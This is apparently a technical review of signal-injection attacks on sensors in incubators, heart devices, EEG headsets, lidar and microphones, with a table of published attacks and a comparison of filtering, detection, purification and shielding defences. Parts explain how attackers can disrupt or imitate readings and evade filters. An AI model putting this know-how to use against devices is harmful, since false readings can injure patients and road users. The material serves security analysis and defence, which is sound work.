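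According to Zhang, researchers have since adapted the idea to other devices. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) still lists secret patterns among the known defences. The idea might also suit the robot fingertip, since a Hall-effect sensor needs a current to work, but Kong and colleagues did not test any defences.

The check detects a false temperature but can't recover the real one, so an attacker who keeps transmitting can still disrupt an incubator by leaving it with no usable skin reading. The incubator could then alert a nurse and switch to controlling air temperature instead.

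## What an attacker can do without knowing the model

An attacker who wants an incubator to overheat a baby has to tune the radio tone, while one who only wants to deprive the incubator of a usable reading can use a much cruder attack. Neither needs to know how the device's program makes its decisions. The table compares twelve published attacks, ordered roughly from least to most use of the model, meaning the classifier or the fixed rules that act on the readings.

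| Tested by | Sensor | Route of entry | Knowledge of the sensor | Knowledge of the model | Effect | Greatest tested distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, 2026 | robot fingertip | radio | a frequency that disturbs it | none | every weight misidentified | under 1 cm |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | lidar | laser pulses | wavelength, sometimes scan position | none | pedestrian hidden | up to 110 m |
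| Trippel and colleagues, 2017 | accelerometer | sound | resonant frequency | none | false steps counted | 10 cm, bare sensors |
| Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2022 | EEG headset | flicker, through the user's eyes | none | none | worse control of a game | the user's own screen |
| Roy and colleagues, 2018 | microphone | ultrasound | a flaw most microphones share | valid phrases | chosen command carried out | 9 m |
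| Tu and colleagues, 2019 | incubator thermometer | radio | frequency found by watching the display | alarm limits | cabin heated or cooled | 2 m |
| Armengol-Urpi and colleagues, 2023 | EEG electrodes | radio | frequency the wires pick up | which rhythm means which letter | chosen letters typed | about 3 m |
| Foo Kune and colleagues, 2013 | heart-device leads | radio | the heart's frequency range | the devices' reactions | pacing stopped, shock given | 1.67 m in air, 8 cm in a synthetic body |
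| Ji and colleagues, 2021 | stabilised camera | sound | resonant frequency | the detector's scores | objects hidden, created or relabelled | 10 cm |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | drone's camera mount | sound | response of an identical mount | a substitute tracker | wrong target followed | source attached to the drone |
| Xie, 2025 | muscle-signal armband | radio | frequency the armband picks up | all parameters | chosen gesture in a quarter of cases | 3 m |
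| Ono and colleagues, 2021 | ECG | wire | the filter's range | all parameters | extra abnormal beats | direct contact |

Eight of the twelve tests date from before 2025, so their distances apply to older devices. Attackers who knew more about the model did not achieve longer range. The lidar attack used no knowledge of the model but reached farthest, because a laser beam spreads very little. Every attack except the flicker required some knowledge of the sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen would not count the flicker as out-of-band injection, since it changes the measured quantity itself.

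### Destroying, shifting and imitating

These attacks follow three strategies. An attacker can destroy information, shift a reading, or imitate another class.

Flooding a lidar or saturating an amplifier destroys information. If the readings are then the same whatever is happening, no classifier can be more accurate than one that always outputs the most common class. Suppose one in a thousand of the fall detector's two-second stretches contains a fall. With a saturated sensor, a classifier that always outputs "no fall" is right 99.9 percent of the time and misses every fall. The attacker did not choose that output but could easily have predicted it. Similarly, a lidar detector that receives no car-shaped cluster of points reports no car, so destroying information can have much the same result as choosing the output.

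Shifting a reading changes the decision only if the true value lies close enough to a threshold. If a monitor calls anything above 38 °C a fever, a false drop of 0.8 °C hides only fevers up to 38.8 °C. The attacker also has to know which direction does harm. This is obvious for a temperature but much less so for a classifier that takes 200 numbers. Xiao and colleagues point out that errors accumulate when a sensor measures a rate of change, as a gyroscope does. A false turn of half a degree per second amounts to 30 degrees after a minute.

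An attacker can imitate another class by sending the signal the sensor would record if that class were present, such as the sound of a spoken command, the rhythm of a fibrillating heart or the laser echoes from a car.

### Why accuracy helps an attacker who imitates

Let $r_B$ be the share of real examples of class $B$ that the classifier recognises, and let $q$ be the chance that a forged example comes through the sensing chain in good enough condition to pass for a real one. The attacker then gets the answer $B$ with a probability of about

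$$q\, r_B .$$

The classifier's parameters do not appear in this expression. With $q = 0.9$, improving the classifier from $r_B = 0.80$ to $0.99$ raises the attacker's success rate from 72 to 89 percent. In these successful attacks, the classifier gives the right answer for the false input it received, as did the lidar detectors that reported a complete false car.

The hard part is making $q$ large, because injection usually adds to the real signal instead of replacing it. In a quiet room, little other sound interferes with a forged voice command. A forged heartbeat fits into the gap between two real ones, and a lidar automatically discards the real echo when it is weaker than the forged one. But to forge a calm brain signal during a seizure, an attacker has to overpower a real signal that is already strong.

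Sensors with many channels are also harder to imitate, since the channels have to agree. Jiang and colleagues find that most radio attacks alter a single converter, which needs no coordination. Creating a false touch at a chosen point on a touchscreen involves an array of converters. Attacks on such arrays make up a growing share of recent work.

### What adversarial training covers

The usual way to harden a classifier against computed attacks is adversarial training. For each training example $x$ with label $y$, an algorithm looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage, and the classifier learns to give the right label anyway:

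$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the classifier $f$, $L$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The resulting classifier tends to resist changes up to $\epsilon$, though usually without a proof. It offers no guarantee against larger changes, and an attacker with a transmitter has no reason to stay below $\epsilon$, since only power and distance limit the signal.

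Raising $\epsilon$ does not solve this. Suppose the recording of a certain fall differs from that of someone sitting down by at most 2 m/s² at any moment. To resist a forged fall, the classifier would have to label every recording within 2 m/s² of the sitting one as "sitting", including the recording of the real fall. Adversarial training may even help an imitator, because it trains the classifier to label anything close to a real fall as "fall", including a forgery that the microphone, amplifier or spring has slightly distorted.

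Training on realistic interference is more likely to help when the interference leaves some of the information intact. In Hossen and colleagues' 2023 watermelon experiment, beta noise ruined logistic regression but barely affected a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the information must have survived the noise and logistic regression failed to use it. Adding examples with beta noise to the training data might have closed much of the gap between the two. Theta noise is less hopeful because it hurt all six classifiers, and those results don't show whether a better-trained one would have resisted it. An adaptive attacker would also switch to a kind of interference that the training left out.

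Training on examples of attacks helps against imitation only if the forged recordings differ detectably from real ones. Suppose a developer adds forged fibrillation to a defibrillator's training data and labels it "attack". If the forged and real recordings are alike, the defibrillator either shocks in both cases or withholds the shock from patients who need it.

### An EEG attack through a public encoder

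*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, August 2026) examines an attacker who knows only part of the model, the encoder. An encoder is a neural network that has learned from many EEG recordings to summarise a new one as a list of numbers. Research groups publish such encoders, and a developer can download one and build a private classifier on top. The paper assumes that the attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings of each class, but can neither see the private classifier nor send it inputs.

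1. The attacker runs the labelled recordings through the encoder.
2. The attacker rescales the resulting numbers, so that features that vary a lot within a class count for less.
3. The average for each class $c$ becomes its prototype.
4. For a recording $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker measures its similarity $s_c(x)$ to every prototype and computes

$$L(x,y) = -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}} .$$

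5. The attacker moves every number in the recording by a fixed small amount in the direction that increases $L$, which makes the recording look less like its own class.

This is a transfer attack that uses the encoder and the prototypes in place of the target. Cong, Liu and Wu tested it on classifiers of imagined movements, emotions and seizures, in 36 set-ups with three general-purpose encoders. The attack lowered average accuracy from 65.6 to 41.4 percent. Random noise lowered it only to 63.7 percent, and an older attack that uses an encoder without labelled examples lowered it to 58.8 percent.

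The attack did more damage when the developer of the private classifier had kept the encoder unchanged and trained only a simple final layer. Balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, dropped by 31.8 percentage points on average for these classifiers, compared with 14.0 points where the developer had retrained the whole network. The attacker's examples did not have to match the target's data closely. In a test on imagined movement, an attacker using recordings of one person from a different dataset still cut balanced accuracy by 16.7 points.

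The attack changed each number by a tenth of the recording's standard deviation, or one percent of its power. Such a small disturbance would be hard to notice, but Cong and colleagues applied it only to stored data. An attacker needs the recording to compute the disturbance, and therefore needs access to the data stream, which Armengol-Urpi and colleagues avoided by using radio. The disturbance also has a different pattern for each electrode, which a single transmitter could hardly produce.

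The formula also requires the correct label $y$. In one seizure set-up, balanced accuracy fell to 7 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. An attacker can lower accuracy that far only by knowing in each case whether the patient is having a seizure and steering the classifier toward the wrong answer. The 41.4 percent average may therefore overstate what an attacker could do to a patient whose condition they cannot see.

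### What knowledge of the model still buys

Knowing the model lets an attacker succeed with a weaker signal, which is harder to detect. In Xie's tests on a gesture classifier, random noise needed far more power than the computed signal to have a similar effect. Cardiologists read Chen and colleagues' altered ECGs as they would any others, but they would very likely have noticed heavy noise.

Knowing the model also gives an attacker more control over the output when they cannot fully imitate the real signal. Xie's computed signal produced the chosen gesture far more often than a fixed signal did. An attacker who could reproduce that gesture's muscle signals on all eight electrodes would not need the network's parameters, but one transmitter cannot do this. Real hardware reduces the advantage. Ono and colleagues' computed heartbeats worked much less often on a volunteer's ECG than in software.

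Xiao and colleagues go further and say that it is crucial to use the model's weaknesses to guide attacks on learned perception. They argue that crude interference often fails because neural networks can pick out useful information from noisy data. The small effect of random noise on the EEG classifiers supports their claim. The results from the robot fingertip and the flooded lidars are evidence against it, and their review of sensor attacks leaves out lidar spoofing because it is in-band. Their claim seems to hold only when the interference is too weak to bury or replace the measurement.

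### The objection from practicality

The best reason not to worry much about these attacks is that hardly anyone has made them work from far away. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues find that most radio attacks still require the attacker to have physical access or be close to the target. Even their "long-range" category typically means several metres. Electric-field attacks had reached at most 7 cm and magnetic-field attacks 15 cm, while a few radio-wave attacks exceeded 6 metres. For other signals, Xiao and colleagues list maximum ranges of about 20 metres for ultrasound against microphones and 7.7 metres for sound against motion sensors. They also warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack.

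According to Jiang and colleagues, the attacker in a controlling attack must also know when the sensor takes its samples and what state it is in, and needs a similar device to practise on. They call this white-box knowledge, but it concerns the sensor's timing, not a classifier. Nearly all controlling attacks so far assume that the attacker can watch the sensor's output while adjusting the signal. The injected voltage depends so strongly on distance and angle that many attacks work only on a stationary target. For a disrupting attack, a continuous tone and a rough idea of the operating frequency can be enough, without synchronisation.

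This contrast is overstated for slow sensors and for imitation. An attacker can play a forged voice command at any moment, as the survey notes, because only the order of the sounds matters. An attack on a thermometer needs the right signal strength but little precise timing. The survey's table classifies the incubator attack as disruption, but its text cites the same study as an example of setting a reading to a precise value.

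The short distances are also weaker evidence than they look. Jiang and colleagues attribute them mostly to laboratory equipment and to researchers aiming only to show that an attack was possible. They consider distances nearly impossible to compare between studies because the equipment and set-ups differ so much, and they ask researchers to report success rates over repeated trials. Until they do, a tested range of two metres does not establish that three metres is safe or that a bigger amplifier would reach ten.

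A false reading may also have no effect on the system as a whole. Xiao and colleagues report that most false vibrations above 5 Hz do not affect flight controllers. Motion sensors of different types usually resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone is unlikely to disturb them all. But combining sensors also creates a weakness, because the software gives most weight to the sensor with the lowest estimated uncertainty. In one driving system, satellite positioning dominated the position estimate whenever uncertainty was high for both the lidar and the motion sensors, and an attacker who forged the satellite signal then could take control of the estimate.

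### How much harm disruption can do

The obstacles to controlling attacks are less reassuring because a safety-critical device can hurt someone even when the false reading is imprecise. A pacemaker that wrongly detects a heartbeat withholds a pacing pulse, whatever the exact shape of the forged beat. At 60 km/h, the top speed in the 2025 road tests, an attacker would need three seconds of scattered laser pulses to hide a pedestrian while the vehicle closes from 70 metres to 20 metres.

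How much people are protected by an attacker's need to be close depends on where the device is. For a heart implant, it probably helps a lot, since the tested range shrank to a few centimetres in salt water. It protects an incubator much less, because a visitor can attack from two metres away or from the next room, although the attack takes time to change the cabin's temperature. At the roadside, anyone can wait for a car to come within range.

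There is little evidence of attacks outside laboratories. Jiang and colleagues write that "reported and suspected" radio attacks have grown rapidly, but the attacks in their table come from research papers. Accidents give clearer evidence of the harm false readings can cause. Xiao and colleagues cite factory explosions, plane crashes and deaths caused by industrial robots that were linked to incorrect sensor measurements, though they don't present any of these as sabotage. A deliberate attack could look much the same afterwards. A device that stores only its final readings keeps no record of the carrier signal, so investigators might well blame a faulty sensor.

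## Why filtering fails when the attack shares the signal's frequencies

Instead of discarding a false reading, a device can try to remove the attacker's signal and keep the real one. Engineers write the measurement as

$$y(t) = s(t) + a(t) + n(t),$$

where $s$ is the real signal, $a$ the attacker's signal as it appears after any demodulation or aliasing, and $n$ ordinary noise. The task is to recover $s$ from $y$. Some attacks do not fit this formula. Saturation destroys part of $s$, and the flicker that Upadhayay and Behzadan tested seems to have weakened $s$ itself, which left nothing to subtract.

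### Low-pass, band-pass and notch filters

An ordinary filter multiplies the signal at each frequency by a number called the gain, usually between 0 and 1. A low-pass filter has a gain near 1 below its cutoff and near 0 above it. A band-pass filter keeps one range of frequencies, and a notch filter removes a narrow range, such as the one around mains hum.

These filters work well if the attack occupies only a small part of the signal band. Suppose a brain rhythm spreads its power evenly over 8 to 12 Hz and an attacker adds a steady tone at 10 Hz. A notch filter 0.2 Hz wide removes the tone and only 5 percent of the rhythm's power.

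However, a narrow notch reacts slowly. This one needs about 1.6 seconds to reduce a new tone to roughly a third of its strength, so an attacker who changed the tone's frequency every second could keep getting past it. The attacker could also spread the power over a wider range of frequencies, forcing the designer to widen the notch and lose more of the rhythm.

A filter can pass some frequencies more strongly than others, but at any single frequency it multiplies the signal and the attack by the same gain. If the attack is three times as strong as the signal at 11 Hz before the filter, it is still three times as strong afterwards.

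### The Wiener filter

A notch throws away all the signal in the range it removes. The Wiener filter, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener developed in the 1940s, reduces each frequency only as far as the interference there justifies. Let $S$, $A$ and $N$ be the power densities (power per hertz) of the signal, attack and noise at one frequency. If the three vary independently, a gain of $G$ leaves an average squared error of

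$$(1-G)^2 S + G^2 (A+N).$$

The first term is the damage to the signal, and the second is the interference that gets through. A higher gain reduces the first and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when

$$G = \frac{S}{S+A+N}.$$

In an invented example without noise, the signal has a power density of 1 from 8 to 12 Hz, and the attack has a power density of 9 from 10 to 12 Hz. The Wiener gain is 1 from 8 to 10 Hz and 0.1 from 10 to 12 Hz. The table gives the errors as percentages of the signal's power.

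| Filter | Damage to the signal | Attack remaining | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 450% | 450% |
| Notch from 10 to 12 Hz | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Wiener | 40.5% | 4.5% | 45% |
| Same Wiener gains, attack moved to 8–10 Hz | 40.5% | 450% | 490.5% |

The Wiener filter has the smallest average error of any linear filter here, but it is only slightly better than the notch. It may help a classifier even less, because the attack still has nine times the signal's power in the upper half of the band. If the classes differ mainly there, the attack continues to mask most of the useful information.

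If the attack has the same spectral shape as the signal, filtering achieves almost nothing. With $A = 9S$ at every frequency, the gain is 0.1 everywhere, so the output is the original mixture at a tenth of its amplitude. Many classifiers first rescale each recording to a standard amplitude, so the filter would make no difference to them. A copied heartbeat or a recorded voice command comes close to this case.

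The drop in squared error from 900 to 90 percent of the signal's power can be misleading, because a filter that always outputs zero would reduce the error to 100 percent.

### When the attacker changes frequency

The Wiener formula requires the attack's spectrum, which the attacker can change at any time. If the attack moves to the lower half of the band and the device keeps its old gains, the filter passes the whole attack and suppresses the clean half of the signal, which is worse than using no filter (last row of the table).

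Software that continuously measures the spectrum can track $S+A+N$, the power density of the measurement, but it also needs to know $S$, which is often what the classifier is supposed to find out. Suppose a brain rhythm has a power of 100 at rest and 60 during an imagined movement, and the device measures 200. An attack of power 100 at rest gives this total, and so does an attack of power 140 during the movement. A filter that assumes a signal power of 100 uses a gain of 0.5 and puts out a power of 50 in both cases, so its output lacks the difference that the classifier needs.

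The formula also assumes that the attack is unrelated to the signal. An attacker can break that assumption by reading the heartbeat before injecting a false one, as Ono and colleagues' equipment did in 2021.

If the signal, attack and noise are all Gaussian (random with a bell-shaped distribution) and their spectra don't change over time, no other method can achieve a smaller average squared error from the same single recording. Doing better requires either another measurement or signals with structure that their spectra don't capture.

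### Subtracting a reference channel

A second sensor channel can help even if the attack has exactly the signal's spectrum. Suppose one channel records $y_1 = s + a$, and another, which is less sensitive to the real signal, records $y_2 = 0.2s + a$. Then

$$y_1 - y_2 = 0.8s,$$

and dividing by 0.8 gives $s$. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the attack's waveform, only how strongly each channel picks up the signal and the attack.

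Subtraction adds noise: if each channel has independent noise of power $N$, the difference has $2N$, and dividing by 0.8 raises this to about $3.1N$. The noise rises steeply as the channels become more alike. If the second channel picked up 90 percent of the signal instead of 20 percent, the noise power would be $200N$, so two neighbouring electrodes would make a poor pair.

The couplings must also stay the same. If the second channel picks up only 90 percent of the attack, the result is $s + 0.125a$. An attack with nine times the signal's power then leaves a remainder with about 14 percent of the signal's power. This is still much better than the Wiener filter's result, but an attacker who tripled the attack's amplitude would make the remainder stronger than the signal.

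A radio attack could even push the two channels in opposite directions. In the 2019 incubator experiments, the frequency of the tone determined whether the temperature reading rose or fell. If the two amplifiers reacted in opposite ways to the same frequency, the subtraction would double the attack's effect instead of cancelling it. An attacker could look for such a frequency on a purchased copy.

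Software can follow a slow drift by computing $y_1 - w y_2$ and adjusting the weight $w$ to minimise the output's power. In the original example, with an attack nine times as powerful as the signal, this gives a weight of about 1.02, which removes nearly all of the attack. Without an attack, the same method gives a weight of 5, which cancels the signal completely. A device should therefore adjust the weight only during an attack, or use a reference that receives almost none of the real signal.

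In *Transduction Shield*, Tu, Tida and colleagues (2021) proposed adding a dummy circuit as such a reference. It matches the sensor's circuit and picks up the same radio interference but does not respond to the quantity being measured. Foo Kune and colleagues suggested a reference conductor for a similar purpose in 2013.

Closely matching the dummy circuit to the main circuit is still the biggest difficulty. According to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, small differences in impedance, layout or filtering can cause both false alarms and missed attacks. The paper also describes duplicating a camera sensor with millions of pixels as impractical. A thermometer with one wire and one amplifier is much better suited to this defense.

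### Separating sources with unknown couplings

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses only the recordings to estimate how strongly each source couples into each sensor. It assumes that several sensors record different mixtures of the same sources and that the sources vary independently.

Suppose $s$ and $a$ each jump between +1 and −1 at random. If the software plots $y_1 = s + a$ against $y_2 = 0.2s + a$, all the measurements fall on the corners of a parallelogram, at $(2, 1.2)$, $(0, 0.8)$, $(0, -0.8)$ and $(-2, -1.2)$. Two of its sides run in the direction $(1, 0.2)$, which gives the signal's couplings, and the other two run in the direction $(1, 1)$, which gives the attack's. Once the software has both directions, it can solve for $s$ and $a$, even if nobody measured the couplings in advance.

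If both sources were Gaussian, the points would form an ellipse, which has no sides to show the directions. Many different couplings would produce the same ellipse. Basic ICA therefore allows at most one Gaussian source. A heartbeat suits the method well because its tall, narrow spikes make its distribution far from Gaussian.

The basic method also needs at least as many sensors as sources, so it cannot help a device with a single thermometer. If one transmitter reaches all the electrodes of a 22-electrode EEG headset in a fixed pattern, the attack counts as one source, and the software could remove it while keeping most of the brain signals. But the pattern would change if the attacker or the user moved, and amplifiers that distort the attack in different ways would split it into several sources.

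Even if ICA separates the sources perfectly, it does not show which one is the attack. It returns them in no particular order and at an arbitrary scale, and a forged brain rhythm may look much like a real one. Identifying the attack would require another clue, such as an implausible pattern across the scalp. ICA can also fail if the attacker synchronizes the injection with the user's own signals, because the sources are then no longer independent.

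### Learned denoising

A neural network can learn more specific differences between a signal and an attack than ICA uses. The strongest physical evidence for this approach comes from Yoshida and colleagues, whose network, PULSAR-Net, recovered vehicles hidden by a flood of laser pulses. The false pulses share the wavelength of the real echoes, but many arrive at a different time, so the network could delete them and keep the echoes.

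Other learned methods use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from examples step by step. *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals* (2026) lists denoisers of this kind for both ECG and EEG from 2025. As a defence against computed attacks, researchers call the method adversarial purification:

1. The software mixes the input $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to get $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more noise.
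2. The diffusion model removes the noise and fills in what typical data would contain.
3. The classifier receives the result.

The added noise hides small changes but leaves large features recognisable. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a feature of size 1 shrinks to 0.89 and the noise has a typical size of 0.45. An attack of size 0.05 shrinks to 0.045, a tenth of the noise, so the model is unlikely to reconstruct it.

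In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) tested purification on digital images. They computed small changes to the pixels, or to the strength and phase of an image's frequency components, to make each classifier fail. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Clean images | Clean images, purified | Attacked images | Attacked images, purified |
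|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B-16 | 80.5 | 76.0 | 0.9 | 74.7 |
| Swin-B | 84.6 | 78.8 | 0.01 | 77.3 |

Purification restored most of the lost accuracy, whether the changes were mainly at high or low frequencies. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by about five to seven percentage points. A device would have this loss all the time, because it cannot know in advance which images an attacker has altered and so must purify every one. The paper's attack targets only the classifier. An adaptive attacker would compute the changes against the purifier and classifier together, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the denoising process is also vulnerable to adversarial images.

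Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) reported much less encouraging results in *REDPHYS*, also on digital images. They attacked models that answer questions about driving, robot manipulation and other physical scenes. They computed the changes on substitute models, so these were transfer attacks. A frequency-based purifier cut the success rate of one such attack only from 48.1 to 42.4 percent. The models answered about 33 percent of the questions wrongly even without an attack, so the attack had added about 15 points and the purifier removed about 6. None of the three defences they tested worked against every type of attack.

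The attack in that test pushed each image towards a picture of a different, plausible scene. It may have survived better because a purifier is less likely to remove something that resembles real content. The two studies also used different purifiers and classifiers, so other explanations are possible.

Adding more noise would remove larger changes, but also more of the real content. *NADD* (2026) describes how a purified sample can then fall into the wrong class. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) attributes part of the problem to adding equally strong noise everywhere in an image. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) applies purification to voices, and it also deals with computed changes to digital data.

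An attacker who injects a copied heartbeat can make it as large as a real one. The copy would then survive the noise added during purification as well as a real beat does, and a model trained on heartbeats would restore it as a heartbeat. If the sensing chain had distorted the copy, purification might even repair it. The image results are therefore weak evidence of how well purification works against attacks that imitate a real event.

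### What no processing can tell apart

If an attack and a real event produce the same measurements, filters, ICA and denoising networks must treat them the same way, as the fall detector's classifier must. Adding a random step to the processing does not help, because both cases still have the same chance of each answer.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, stated this condition exactly for linear systems, such as simple models of power and water networks. Let $y(x, u, t)$ be the measurements at time $t$ if the system starts in state $x$ and the attacker injects $u$. A monitor that observes the system continuously cannot detect the attack if and only if some pair of starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ satisfies

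$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t)\quad\text{for all } t .$$

In other words, the measurements under attack must match what the system could have produced without one.

For a single sensor without noise, this means the attacker must inject $a = s_2 - s_1$, where $s_1$ is the signal that is really present and $s_2$ is some other plausible signal. For a microphone in a quiet room, $s_1$ is close to zero, so a good copy of $s_2$ is enough. To fake a calm EEG during a seizure, the attacker must cancel $s_1$, which requires knowing it from moment to moment.

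The limit depends on the whole set of measurements, including their timing. A skin temperature of 35.2 °C is plausible, but a drop from 36.0 to 35.2 °C within a second is not. Pasqualetti and colleagues call a monitor static if it ignores how the measurements change over time and dynamic if it uses those changes. A dynamic monitor could catch the sudden drop but might miss a tone that the incubator's attacker strengthened slowly enough to resemble natural cooling.

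Adding a secret test signal to a linear system provably does not help detect the strongest attacker. The test signal adds the same response to the measurements with or without the attack, so it cannot reveal the attack. The proof does not cover a secret challenge that switches the sensor itself on and off, since that changes how the real signal reaches the measurement.

The attacker in these proofs knows the whole system and its current state. An attacker who knows less will usually leave some difference between the injected signal and a genuine one, such as the nonlinear trace of an ultrasonic command.

 

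Noise can also make a detector confuse an attack with a real event when their noise-free measurements differ. Suppose the two are equally likely, and these measurements differ by $d$ standard deviations of Gaussian noise. Even the best possible detector is wrong half the time for $d = 0$, 31 percent of the time for $d = 1$ and 7 percent for $d = 3$.

### Detecting an attack and recovering the signal

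Detecting an attack is often much easier than recovering the original signal. In the Wiener example, the attack raises the power between 10 and 12 Hz to ten times its normal level. A simple threshold would catch this, but the best linear filter still leaves an error of 45 percent.

Extra sensors help with both tasks, but recovery needs more of them. If two thermometers in the same place read 36 and 38 °C, at least one reading is wrong, but the device can't tell which from the readings alone. If a third thermometer also reads 38 °C, the device can reject the 36, as long as the attacker has altered only one reading. The table gives the largest number of altered readings that a device can always handle, ignoring noise.

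| Thermometers | Can detect that some are false | Can identify which are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

These numbers follow from a general result by Pasqualetti and colleagues. There is an attack on $k$ channels that a monitor cannot identify exactly when there is an attack on at most $2k$ channels that it cannot detect. In a companion paper, they designed monitors that detect every detectable attack, but showed that working out which channels the attacker has altered is computationally hard, which makes identification slow in large systems.

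The result depends on the number of altered channels, not the number of transmitters. If a single radio tone shifts all the readings by the same amount, even five thermometers will show the same false temperature.

One current method for camera sensors detects an attack but does not recover the original image. Many sensors contain permanently shielded pixels that the camera uses to measure its dark level. These pixels should stay dark whatever the scene, so bright values in them suggest radio interference. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* imitated them by covering part of the image area on four sensor models, because most manufacturers do not give users access to the real ones. The spread of the covered pixels' values averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 during one.

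When a simple threshold on this spread was set so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally likely, both rates were between 0.9 and 4.2 percent, depending on the sensor. The threshold also detected weak attacks that left barely visible stripes. At a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would raise nearly one false alarm per second, so the researchers suggest combining several pictures before raising an alarm.

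They calculate that an attacker would have only about a $10^{-47}$ chance of escaping detection in 30 pictures in a row, assuming that the detector's errors are independent. But an attacker who found a signal that escaped once could keep transmitting it, and it would probably escape again, so the real chance could be far higher.

Subtracting the dark pixels' values would not restore the scene, and the researchers did not attempt it. The dark pixels do not show what the picture should have contained, and one sensor had 16 of them in each row beside 2,592 image pixels. The interference can also affect neighbouring pixels differently or destroy whole rows.

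## Comparing defences at the sensor and before the classifier

Detecting radio interference in a camera's dark pixels does not recover the lost picture. Keeping the interference out would be better, but researchers have tested few ways of doing so. Jiang and colleagues count more than 70 papers on radio attacks published between 2013 and 2025. Most of these papers spend a few lines suggesting shielding, filtering or better wiring, and Jiang and colleagues warn that such untested advice makes the attacks look easy to stop.

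The ratings for defences against radio attacks reflect what an attacker would need to get past each one. "Low" means a stronger or better-aimed transmitter is enough. "Moderate" means the attacker needs more knowledge of the target and finer control of the signal, and "high" means the defence removes the weakness altogether. The table also lists each defence's assumptions and whether it still works under spectral overlap, when the attack occupies the signal band.

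| Defence | What it assumes | What it does | Under spectral overlap | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | the attacker's power is limited | prevents | works if the attack is of another physical kind | low |
| Filter before the amplifier | the attack arrives at other frequencies | prevents | fails if the attack arrives in the signal band | low |
| Optical fibre instead of wire | the attack enters through the wiring | prevents | works | high |
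| Unpredictable sampling | the attacker relies on regular samples | turns control into disruption | works on false waves, not on constant offsets | moderate |
| Checks at secret moments | the attacker cannot predict or follow them | detects | works | high in the table, moderate in the text |
| Comparing sensors | enough sensors are unaffected | detects, sometimes recovers | works | high, as part of anomaly detection |
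| Rejecting unusual readings | the attack looks abnormal | detects | fails against a good copy | high, as part of anomaly detection |
| Cleaning the signal | signal and attack differ in a known way | recovers | works only if such a difference remains | moderate |

Jiang and colleagues give secret checks, which they call authentication, two contradictory ratings. "Moderate" fits their definition better, because an attacker can still succeed by imitating normal behaviour and causing a harmful error only at a few key moments. The "high" rating for anomaly detection also looks too generous. Anomaly detection removes no weakness, and according to the same survey, it needs deep knowledge of the device and can be confused by harmless but unexpected changes.

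### Keeping the energy out

A shield reflects or absorbs the attacker's signal before it reaches the circuit. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels, and a reduction of 40 dB leaves one ten-thousandth of the power, since

$$10\log_{10}(10{,}000) = 40 .$$

An attacker can therefore cancel out the shield by transmitting 10,000 times the power, which is why Jiang and colleagues rate shielding as low.

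That rating understates how well shielding works against an attacker who has to stay hidden. If one watt was enough without the shield, the attacker now needs ten kilowatts, and a hospital visitor could hardly carry a transmitter that powerful. In open space, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the same shield cuts an attack's range to a hundredth, from two metres to two centimetres. The offset a tone causes in a thermometer is proportional to the tone's power, so the shield would reduce an 8 °C offset to less than a thousandth of a degree.

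These figures hold only if the shield has no gaps, and the incubator that Tu and colleagues attacked in 2019 already had aluminium panels around its case. A shield also has to let in whatever the sensor measures. A lidar's window must pass the lidar's own wavelength, and a microphone needs an opening for sound. Barua and Al Faruque wrote in 2022 that no shield, however thick, can stop magnetic fields of every strength, so a designer cannot rely on shielding alone.

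Optical fibre carries data as light, so radio waves cannot induce a voltage in it. Jiang and colleagues cite tests in which fibre resisted even intense interference, but switching to it requires an expensive redesign. It protects only the connection it replaces. The transducer and the amplifier ahead of the fibre still contain metal that can pick up radio waves, and sound can still shake an accelerometer.

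A cheaper option is to measure the voltage difference between two wires, as modern heart implants do. Jiang and colleagues rate the protection this gives as moderate because attackers have learned to induce different voltages in the two wires. *Physical Layer Data Integrity Attacks and Defenses in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a dissertation from Virginia Tech, compared this method on circuit boards with optical fibre, rows of grounded holes beside the wiring, and a switch that keeps changing the signal's route. Attacks on wiring inside a board were harder than other radio attacks but still possible with enough power.

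Designers can also raise the circuit's operating voltage, so that the same interference makes up a smaller share of the signal. But battery-powered devices are moving to lower voltages to save energy. All these measures protect only the entry points that a designer knows about. Jiang and colleagues found no systematic way to identify every wire that could act as an antenna, so manufacturers tend to learn about a vulnerable wire from a published attack and then fix that one.

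### Changing how the device samples

Random sampling times prevent an attacker from holding an accelerometer's false reading steady, but the false vibration remains as noise. Experts used to consider such randomisation highly robust, according to Jiang and colleagues, who rate it as moderately robust because newer work suggests that attackers can synchronise with some pseudo-random patterns, which a device computes by a fixed rule. Delays drawn from physical noise should be harder to predict.

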